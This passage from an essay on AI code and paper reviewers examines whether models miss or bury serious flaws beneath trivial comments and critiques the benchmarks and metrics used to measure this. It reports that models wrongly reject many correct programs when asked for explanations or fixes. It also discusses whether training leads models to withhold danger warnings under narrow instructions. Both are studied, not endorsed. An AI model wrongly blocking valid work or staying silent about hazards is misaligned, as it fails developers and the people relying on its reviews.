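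Here is how the bonus could affect a review of the shop's code. The reward scores are hypothetical:

| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total, *b* = 0 | Total, *b* = 0.2 | Total, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection only | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Injection and missing error handling | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | **2.3** | 2.9 |
| Both of these and the two misspellings | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | **3.4** |

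With a moderate bonus, the search adds a second useful comment, and with a large one it also adds the misspellings. The bonus is the same for a misspelling as for an injection vulnerability, so only the reward score can exclude trivial comments.

In the standard setting, critiques had four highlights on average. Higher bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but also led to more false or trivial claims. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training other models, because finding out would require a complete and expensive round of training at each setting.

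Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious and sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural mistakes, perhaps partly because it had less training. The human ratings apparently pushed it towards fewer, more reliable comments rather than many small ones. Raters had instructions to prefer concise critiques without nitpicks, so different instructions might have had a different effect.

### Whether training puts obedience above warnings

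Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting danger. This would explain why models from different companies behaved so differently under the same narrow request, but it is unconfirmed, and the models also differ in their training text, size and system instructions.

A controlled test would start with several copies of one partly trained model. The copies would receive the same further training, except that raters would reward warnings outside the task in a different share of the examples for each copy. Every copy would then receive the radiology cases with both the focused and the open instruction. If the weighting is the cause, the copies should all report the dangerous findings when asked for everything, but differ when asked only about the nodule. If they also differed under the open instruction, the training would also have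 changed what they could detect or how much they reported in general.

The test would also need cases with nothing dangerous in them, to catch a copy that warns about everything. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. This made part of such a comparison possible for code, but the two models then differed in much more than the weight given to warnings.

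Outsiders without access to a company's training could still learn something from the instructions it gives its raters, especially if these cover how to score an answer that interrupts a narrow task with a warning. The instructions would show what the company intended to reward, but not how much the training changed the model.

### Asking for explanations and corrections

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking models to explain their verdicts on code often increased the number of correct programs they rejected. They collected over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked five models whether each program met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

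The table shows the results for HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks.

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
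| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% | 31% | 49% | 7% | 15% | 5% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on this collection and the other two. The request for an explanation had mixed effects on its own. With it, Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs on this collection, but Mistral also accepted twice as many faulty ones.

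The longest prompt prevented four wrongful approvals by GPT-4o but caused 77 additional wrongful rejections. That trade-off might be good for pacemaker software but terrible for a company with hundreds of pull requests a day.

The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have helped them reach it. The prompt itself must have changed the verdict. A request for a correction may imply that the code needs one.

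This pressure to find fault mostly produced false claims of functional errors rather than nitpicks. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement, and in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at the edge of a range, such as "less than" where the code supposedly needed "less than or equal to". Complaints about style and speed were rare, partly because the prompt's question was about the requirement and the longest version included instructions to ignore indentation and missing type labels.

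An invented logic error can waste more of a programmer's time than a comment about spelling, which takes seconds to check. Even when models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations weren't always reliable. They nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong result, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of programs.

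Jin and Chen reduced wrongful rejections with a filter that runs the original program and the model's correction on a set of tests. If both pass and give the same results, the filter treats the correction as unnecessary and approves the original. On average across the five models, wrongful rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. Wrongful approvals rose a little for most models, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o.

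The filter had the advantage of using the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs are supposed to pass. Few real pull requests come with such thorough tests. Tests can also miss the most serious flaws. If the shop's tests contain only ordinary searches, both `find_orders` and a version with a parameterized query pass them. The filter would detect no difference between the two and approve the original code, including its injection vulnerability.

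### Asking only for significant concerns

A prompt can discourage nitpicks by limiting the model to serious problems, but its examples may still allow them. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for an internal review tool at the telecommunications company. The simplest prompt limits comments to significant concerns and calls for none if the code is satisfactory. A more detailed prompt also specifies "significant issues", but its examples range from runtime errors and faulty logic to naming and readability, so a model could comment on a name and still be following the prompt.

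Ramesh and colleagues did not compare reviews with and without the request for significant concerns, so their results can't show whether the request worked. CR-Bench-v2's instruction to ignore style was not tested this way either. One of the Ericsson surveys used a different prompt, which asked for things to improve in fewer than 50 words. Experienced developers made 6 positive, 8 neutral and 10 negative comments on the resulting reviews. They liked suggestions for more meaningful variable names, among other things, so developers don't always see comments on naming as nitpicks.

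Another survey asked nine developers about the tool after they had used it for 15 days. Four agreed that it had saved them time. When asked what was wrong with unsatisfactory reviews, four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it got facts wrong. These numbers are small, and the models Ramesh and colleagues compared were versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current models.

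Meta's prompt lists 12 kinds of issue for the model to look for. Three are possible failures: division by zero, a missing check before looking something up, and a file or connection that the program never closes. The other nine cover matters such as names, duplicated code, long functions, documentation and typos, and none covers security. Wong and colleagues chose these issues deliberately, because they built the tool to improve code quality and plan to add security later. A programmer who judged the model by these reviews might conclude that it prefers small issues, although most of the issues listed in the prompt are small.

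The same mismatch may explain one of the trivial comments that Wong and colleagues give as examples. A model suggested moving code into a shared helper because three functions fetched a piece of data in the same simple way. Wong and colleagues find the suggestion puzzling, since the code was only three lines long, but the first item in the prompt is an instruction to combine duplicated logic. Their other example is a false alarm rather than a nitpick, since the model warned of a memory leak in a C++ command that allocates no new memory.

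### Filtering the comments afterwards

Developers can also let a model comment freely and remove the weaker comments before anybody sees them. At Meta, a second model scores each issue from 0 to 10. It is instructed to give 8 to 10 only to major bugs and security concerns, 3 to 7 to minor but correct issues, and 0 to incorrect ones. Further rules, which vary by issue type and programming language, remove more comments.

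Wong and colleagues tested the system on about 80 code changes. Their precision and recall figures imply that the changes contained around 190 known issues, which allows an estimate of how many comments passed the filters.

| System | Comments | Comments that match a known issue | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's trained Llama model, no filters | 131 | about 18 | 13.5% | 9.3% |
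| The same model with filters | about 3 | about 2 | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no filters | 193 | about 59 | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with filters | about 42 | about 22 | 51.6% | 11.5% |

The filters made Meta's system much more precise, but they discarded nearly nine in ten of its correct comments. Only about three comments were left across all 80 changes, so the 78.2% is an unreliable estimate. Wong and colleagues chose this balance because developers wanted valid comments and could accept some missed issues. That is reasonable for naming and duplication, but the same settings would be dangerous for security, where even one missed issue may be serious.

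Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the known issues, and engineers then confirmed them. This favours Claude in the comparison, and any system that found a real problem all three models had missed would be marked down for it. Wong and colleagues also don't report how many severe issues the filters removed, so the table doesn't show whether the remaining comments were the most important.

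Wong and colleagues trained the scoring model on developers' feedback about earlier comments, then compared it with the untrained version on 1,000 issues. The two clearly disagreed on 38 issues, and the trained model called 35 of those invalid. It also gave lower scores to the kinds of comment that had drawn the most complaints, including those about documentation. This kind of feedback can therefore reduce nitpicks but not missed problems.

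### Listing every issue and then selecting

A model prompted to report only the most important issue must rank problems before it reports anything. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with prompting for every potential issue in order of importance, using DeepSeek-V3 on 1,438 short code changes in Go.

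A second model then revised the code according to each comment. A review succeeded if at least one of its comments led to exactly the revision the programmer had made after the human review. The single-issue prompt succeeded in 17.15% of cases and the list prompt in 21.83%. The human reviewers' own comments succeeded in only 36.09%, because the second model often failed to turn a good comment into the right revision.

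Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can identify some issues that it fails to put first. But the list had an advantage because it contained 3.1 comments on average and was scored only on its best one. Comparing the single comment with the first comment on the list would be fairer.

The score also measures agreement with a human reviewer, not severity. In one example, the reviewer asked whether the code should use a newer version of an interface, while the model, given the single-issue prompt, suggested checking that something existed before deleting it. The model's answer counted as wrong because it raised a different issue, regardless of which issue was more serious.

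Giving the model related code as well raised the success rate to 25.59%. Combining the comments written with and without that code raised it to 28.00%, but left the programmer with an average of 7.2 comments to read. Sun and colleagues used the second model to shorten the list, dropping any comment that led to no change in the code or to the same change as a comment higher up. Together with a limit of five comments, this cut the average to 3.1 with almost no loss of success.

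This selection removes vague and repeated remarks but does not measure severity. A spelling correction would usually be kept because it leads to an obvious edit. A warning that customers can read each other's invoices might be removed if the fix belongs in another file, because the second model would leave the code it was given unchanged.

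## Measuring whether the most serious issues come first

Many scores for code review ignore severity, so a filter that drops a warning about leaked invoices but keeps a spelling correction may lose no points. Older benchmarks often compare the wording of an AI comment with that of a human reviewer's. Pereira and colleagues object that this rewards similarity to the human comment rather than detection of a defect. If the human reviewer mentioned only a typo, a model that does the same scores better than one that explains an injection vulnerability. Many other metrics exist. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, cite an earlier review that counted 457 metrics in 112 studies.

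### One critical flaw and six misspellings

Suppose a pull request contains one critical flaw and six misspellings. A benchmark gives the flaw a weight of 4 and each misspelling a weight of 0.5, and calculates

weighted recall = total weight of the reported issues / total weight of all known issues

The weights add up to 7, which happens to be the number of issues too. Here is how four possible reviews would score:

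| Review | Recall | Weighted recall | Recall of critical flaws | Critical flaw in the first three comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings only | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0 | No |
| Critical flaw only | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1 | Yes |
| Misspellings, then the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| The flaw, then misspellings | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The review that misses the critical flaw scores higher on plain recall but lower once the errors are weighted. The weights reverse the order only because the file has few misspellings. The flaw weighs as much as eight misspellings, so if the file had nine, the spelling-only review would again score higher, by 0.53 to 0.47. A larger weight for the flaw only raises the number of misspellings needed for this to happen.

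Zheng and colleagues computed recall separately for each severity level, which avoids this problem because finding more typos can't make up for missing a critical flaw. But this method needs enough examples at each level, and critical flaws are usually rare.

Only the last column, which shows recall of critical flaws within the first *k* comments (here *k* = 3), distinguishes the third review from the fourth. The choice of *k* can change which model looks better. Xi and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Grok tied within the first three passages, but DeepSeek was well ahead within the first ten, partly because it listed more passages.

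A sensible *k* is the number of comments people read. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), a study of software that detects network attacks, sets *k* at ten because most security analysts review 5 to 15 alerts in a session. It also warns that much larger values of *k* hide differences between systems.

### A comparison in which the weights change the winner

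*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 150 code changes. In 100 of them, a program had inserted a known type of bug into a short code template. The other 50 were real pull requests that fixed bugs in projects such as React and Flask. A critical finding counted as 4, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

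F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares two of Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.486 | 0.558 |
| Recall | 0.293 | 0.248 |
| F1 | 0.365 | 0.343 |
| Severity-weighted F1 | 0.485 | 0.543 |

Haiku scored best on plain F1 and cost about a third as much per review, so Kumar and colleagues recommend it. Sonnet leads in the last row, so a team that cares mainly about severe bugs could choose it instead. Kumar and colleagues attribute that lead to Sonnet's more conservative style, with fewer findings and a higher share of them correct. They don't report weighted precision and weighted recall separately, so Sonnet may have found more of the severe bugs or may just have raised fewer severe false alarms.

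Both gaps are small. Haiku and Sonnet differ by 0.022 on plain F1, while GPT-5.4 mini's score differed by 0.053 between two experiments (0.806 on the 100 synthetic bugs in one and 0.753 on the synthetic part of the other). Haiku also beat Sonnet on a separate benchmark from the company Martian, by 36.4% to 27.1%. Kumar and colleagues give no severity-weighted scores for that benchmark, so nobody has repeated the result that favours Sonnet.

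All five models did far worse on the real pull requests:

| Model | F1, synthetic bugs | F1, real pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Kumar and colleagues consider length the main reason. Haiku's F1 was 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines, 0.800 on 10 to 50 lines, 0.070 on 50 to 150 lines and 0.043 on longer changes. But no synthetic change had more than 40 lines, and every real one had at least 20. All 92 changes of fewer than 10 lines were therefore synthetic, and all 48 of more than 50 lines were real, so these data can't separate the effect of length from that of real code.

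The answer key may be a bigger problem than either. For the real pull requests, a program marked the places each fix changed as bug locations, and no person checked them. A fix that changed five places could count as five bugs. Kumar and colleagues also don't say whether they reversed the fixes before the review. If they didn't, the models had to find bugs in the code that fixed them.

Martian's benchmark also uses 50 real pull requests, but people chose the comments that a good reviewer should make. Haiku's F1 was more than five times as high on this benchmark as on the real pull requests with automatic labels. Poor automatic labels therefore probably explain much of the collapse. The severity-weighted scores depend on the same labels.

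Some of the paper's other figures are also inconsistent. It reports that merging Haiku's and Sonnet's findings lowered recall from 0.293 to 0.226, but a merged list can't contain fewer of the known bugs than Haiku's list alone. Kumar and colleagues probably scored the merged lists differently, so their conclusion that combining models doesn't help is doubtful. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 real pull requests, found that merging several reviews and discarding wrong suggestions improved the results considerably.

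### Critical and minor flaws in 600 papers

PRISM, the benchmark for reviewers of scientific papers, reports recall by severity and also tries to measure order. Phan and colleagues took 200 papers from each of three recent machine learning conferences and had five AI systems review all 600. They then processed these reviews and the conferences' own human reviews in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracted every criticism from the reviews of a paper and grouped those that described the same flaw.
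2. The same model checked each flaw against the paper and discarded any that it judged invalid.
3. It labelled the remaining flaws critical or minor. A flaw was critical if repairing it required new experiments, a revised proof or a change to a core claim, and minor if editing the text was enough.
4. The combined list became the answer key for the paper, and each reviewer's recall was the share of that list it had found.

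| Reviewer | Recall, critical flaws | Recall, minor flaws | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.311 | 0.253 | 0.975 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 | 0.972 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 | 0.967 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 | 0.977 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.969 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.984 |

TreeReview comes closest to noticing small problems while missing large ones. It found more minor flaws than the human reviewers but fewer critical ones. About 26% of the evidence in its reviews concerned clarity and presentation, compared with 9.5% for people. Reviewer2, which ran on a similar Qwen model with different prompts, found the largest number of critical flaws. Phan and colleagues conclude that a focus on the surface comes from how developers structure the reviewing process and is not inherent in language models. The comparison supports this, though the two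 Qwen models weren't identical.

In PRISM, a reviewer's recall depends on who else reviewed the paper. In one case study, the human reviewers and Reviewer2 each found 11 valid flaws, two of which were the same, so the full list had 20 and both had a recall of 55%. If another system had found 20 other valid flaws, their recall would have dropped to 27.5%. Reviewer2 reported by far the most flaws, so it supplied much of the list used to score every reviewer, including itself.

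Phan and colleagues also compared accepted and rejected papers. The human reviewers' critical-flaw score was 0.049 higher for rejected papers, a statistically significant difference. None of the AI systems showed a significant difference, and Phan and colleagues infer that AI reviewers apply the same standard whatever the quality of the paper. But Reviewer2's difference was slightly larger than the humans', at 0.058, and was not significant only because its scores varied more. The result therefore shows only that the human difference was more consistent.

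### What a ranking score of 0.97 can show

The last column of the table is the normalised Critique Prioritization Score, or nCPS. It gives a critical flaw a weight *w* of 2 and a minor flaw a weight of 1, and reduces the weight according to the flaw's position *p* in the review:

CPS = Σ *w* / log₂(*p* + 1)

nCPS = CPS / iCPS

iCPS is the score for the ideal order, in which all the critical flaws come first. Every reviewer averaged about 0.97, and Phan and colleagues call ranking flaws "a solved problem for modern LLMs".

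A simple test shows how little the score reacts to burial. If a review reports five minor flaws and then a critical one,

CPS = 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 + 1/log₂5 + 1/log₂6 + 2/log₂7 = 3.66

iCPS = 2/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 + 1/log₂5 + 1/log₂6 + 1/log₂7 = 4.30

so the nCPS is 0.85, although the critical flaw comes last. If 20 minor flaws come first, the score is 0.91. It goes up because the many minor flaws are worth nearly the same in either order, and they make up more of the total. With one critical flaw in a review, the score can't fall below 0.84.

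Missing a flaw doesn't affect the score. In PRISM's worked example, a reviewer finds two of three critical flaws and two of three minor ones. Phan and colleagues calculate the ideal score from the four flaws that the reviewer found, so the two missed flaws don't count. A reviewer who misses the only critical flaw and reports six misspellings therefore gets 1.0, because any order of six equally weighted flaws is ideal.

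The nCPS is adapted from normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search engines. The standard version doesn't have this gap. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026) defines it with an ideal ranking that includes all the relevant items, whether or not the system found them. The table shows both versions applied to the pull request with one critical flaw and six misspellings. The last column uses the standard ideal ranking and the weights of 4 and 0.5.

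| Review | nCPS | Standard ideal, weights 4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw, then misspellings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Critical flaw only | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Misspellings, then the flaw | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Misspellings only | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The second version puts the four reviews in a reasonable order. Both changes are necessary. With the standard ideal and PRISM's weights of 2 and 1, the spelling-only review would get 0.71, while the review that reports only the critical flaw would get 0.43.

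An average of 0.97 can occur even if reviews list flaws in random order, because any review whose valid flaws all have the same severity automatically scores 1.0. A review with one critical flaw and five minor ones would score 0.90 on average in random order. If 30% of reviews were like that and the other 70% each had valid flaws of equal severity, the overall average would still be 0.97.

SEA found the smallest share of critical flaws and had the highest ranking score, possibly because many of its reviews mentioned no critical flaws that could be placed too late. Reviewer2 found many flaws of both kinds, so its score of 0.972 is better evidence that it usually put critical flaws early. The scores don't show whether a reviewer found the most serious flaw in a paper, and they differ too little to show which reviewer orders its comments best.

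The order may also partly reflect the format of conference reviews. Phan and colleagues describe the score as measuring order within each section of a review. If they calculated it that way, a review's score doesn't drop when a critical flaw appears under "Questions" after a long list of small complaints under "Weaknesses".

### Who decides which flaws are severe

These measures all need a severity label for every issue, and a language model usually assigns it in the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 using the bug report and the fix. A model also labelled the defects in MCR-Bench. Zheng and colleagues ran the process three times, kept a task only if the descriptions and status of its defects matched across the runs, and had developers check the remaining tasks.

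To test PRISM's labels, 15 senior researchers rated flaws from 25 of the papers. Their agreement with the model on severity had a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If the researchers and the model each called half of the flaws critical, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.33 would mean they agreed on about two flaws in three. Phan and colleagues also report 100% agreement to within one level, but no other result was possible because there are only two levels.

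When a benchmark's severity labels are unreliable, a model that finds critical flaws more often than minor ones can appear to find both at similar rates. Suppose a model finds 60% of the critical flaws and 20% of the minor ones, but a quarter of the flaws under each label belong under the other. Its measured recall would be 50% for critical flaws and 30% for minor ones, which cuts the difference from 40 percentage points to 20.

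Some disagreements come from how seriousness is defined. PRISM's rule depends mostly on how much work a repair takes, which is reasonable for a scientific paper but would fail elsewhere. The "every hour" error in the paracetamol leaflet and the online shop's unparameterized query are both serious, but each takes only a moment to fix. Even for papers, the labels can be surprising. In the case study with 20 valid flaws, all 20 were labeled minor, including an unproven assumption in a theoretical result and the lack of any direct test of a claim about what the method learns.

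It can help to compare issues with each other instead of rating them one at a time. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that finds problems in the design of apps. When its model rated each problem's severity, many of the ratings were identical on both a three-point and a five-point scale, so the researchers had it rank the problems instead. A ranking shows which problem a developer should read about first, but not whether that problem is serious or just the worst of several nitpicks.

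### Errors by judges and gaps in the answer key

Measuring this also requires judging whether a comment describes a known flaw, which models do well when the question is narrow. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether security findings matched known vulnerabilities, and two security researchers checked 50 of its decisions. The researchers agreed with each other every time and with the model 48 times. In the other two cases, the model had rejected a real match.

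The judges in CR-Bench-v2 had a harder task because they also had to tell useful comments from noise. Three experienced developers did the same for 60 comments, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The model matched the majority of the developers on 71.7% of the comments. When experts disagree this much, part of the model's apparent error reflects uncertainty about the right answer.

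A judge that rejects real matches may also do so at different rates for serious and minor errors. Two comments on the same misspelling look nearly identical, while reviewers can describe a broken proof or a missing security check in many ways. If the judge rejects more matches when the wording differs, it will lower the measured recall of serious flaws more than that of typos, and the model will seem to focus on minor errors more than it does. None of these studies measured the judge's errors separately by severity.

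Changing the judge can change the scores a good deal. When Phan and colleagues repeated their evaluation of 150 papers with a second model, recall of critical flaws fell from 0.613 to 0.509 for Reviewer2 and from 0.332 to 0.279 for DeepReview, so Reviewer2 stayed well ahead. Pereira and colleagues' three judges also gave different scores but mostly ranked the systems the same way. Comparisons between reviewers are therefore more reliable than absolute scores, provided that the same judge scores both.

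Phan and colleagues also report that no reviewer, human or AI, invented a critical flaw. This is less reassuring than it sounds because their prompt asks for a severity label only if a flaw is valid, so an invented flaw could not properly be labeled critical.

Real flaws missing from the answer key are harder to correct for. Kumar and colleagues can count a correct finding as a false alarm if it matches nothing on their list. With their weights, the penalty for reporting a real critical flaw that nobody had listed would be eight times the penalty for a wrong spelling correction. CR-Bench-v2 avoids this penalty by counting correct comments about unlisted flaws as useful, regardless of how severe the flaws are.

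An old method for counting animals gives a rough idea of how many flaws an answer key may lack. If two people independently catch and mark animals, a small overlap between their catches means that there are many more animals in the area. In PRISM's case study, two sets of 11 flaws had two in common, which suggests a total of

11 × 11 / 2 ≈ 60

valid flaws, three times as many as the list contained. This is probably too high, because the human reviewers and Reviewer2 tended to look for different kinds of flaw, which makes the overlap smaller. Still, a list compiled from existing reviews is clearly incomplete. Planted errors partly solve the problem, because recall of the planted flaw doesn't depend on what else the document contains.

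### Separating omission, burial and displacement

A single experiment can measure all three failures if it combines planted errors with a record of the order of the comments:

1. The experimenter collects documents with one serious planted flaw each. Several experts rate the flaws without seeing each other's ratings, and the experimenter keeps only those that all of them consider serious.
2. The experimenter makes a copy of each document with added misspellings, as in the displacement experiment described earlier, and repaired versions of both to measure false alarms.
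3. The model reviews every version several times under an open instruction that also asks for the most serious issue first.
4. A judge who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment decides, for each comment, whether it describes the planted flaw and whether it is trivial. People check a sample of these decisions for each level of severity.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a model reports the flaw in 164 of 200 documents without typos and in 140 with them. This time the experimenter also records where the flaw appears. These are hypothetical results:

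| Result | Without typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw among the first three comments | 156 | 105 |
| Flaw reported later, after at least three trivial comments | 8 | 35 |
| Flaw not reported | 36 | 60 |

With typos, the omission rate is 60 of 200, or 30%. The burial rate is 35 of the 140 reviews that report the flaw, or 25%. Displacement is 24 documents, the net loss from the earlier example.

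The table also shows that a reader who stops after three comments sees the flaw in 51 fewer documents when there are typos. In 24 of these, the model no longer reports the flaw, and in the other 27 it reports the flaw only after the third comment. Sorting the comments by severity could fix the 27 late reports, but the 24 omissions need a different remedy.

The direct questions and narrow instructions described earlier can then help to find out why the model omits a flaw.

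Existing benchmarks already supply most of the parts:

| Part of the experiment | Where it exists | What is missing there |
|---|---|---|
| One known serious flaw per document | Xi and colleagues, for papers; Pereira and colleagues, for code | Known trivial errors in the same document |
| Serious and trivial issues with severity labels | Zheng and colleagues; Phan and colleagues | Control over which issues appear together |
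| Several planted errors of varying severity | Zubeldia and colleagues | Copies in which the serious error is the only planted one |
| Findings in order of importance | Xi and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Trivial errors that could come first |
| The same input under open and narrow instructions | Shin | Changes to the text |
| The same flaw with and without typos | None of these | |

The last row would take fairly little work to add. Xi and colleagues have released their 713 altered papers, and a short program could misspell words outside the flawed passages. Even GPT-5 missed about three in five of the flaws, and papers in which the model misses the flaw with or without the misspellings can't show displacement. That would still leave about 280 papers in which a model of that ability reports the flaw before the misspellings are added, and newer models would probably report more.
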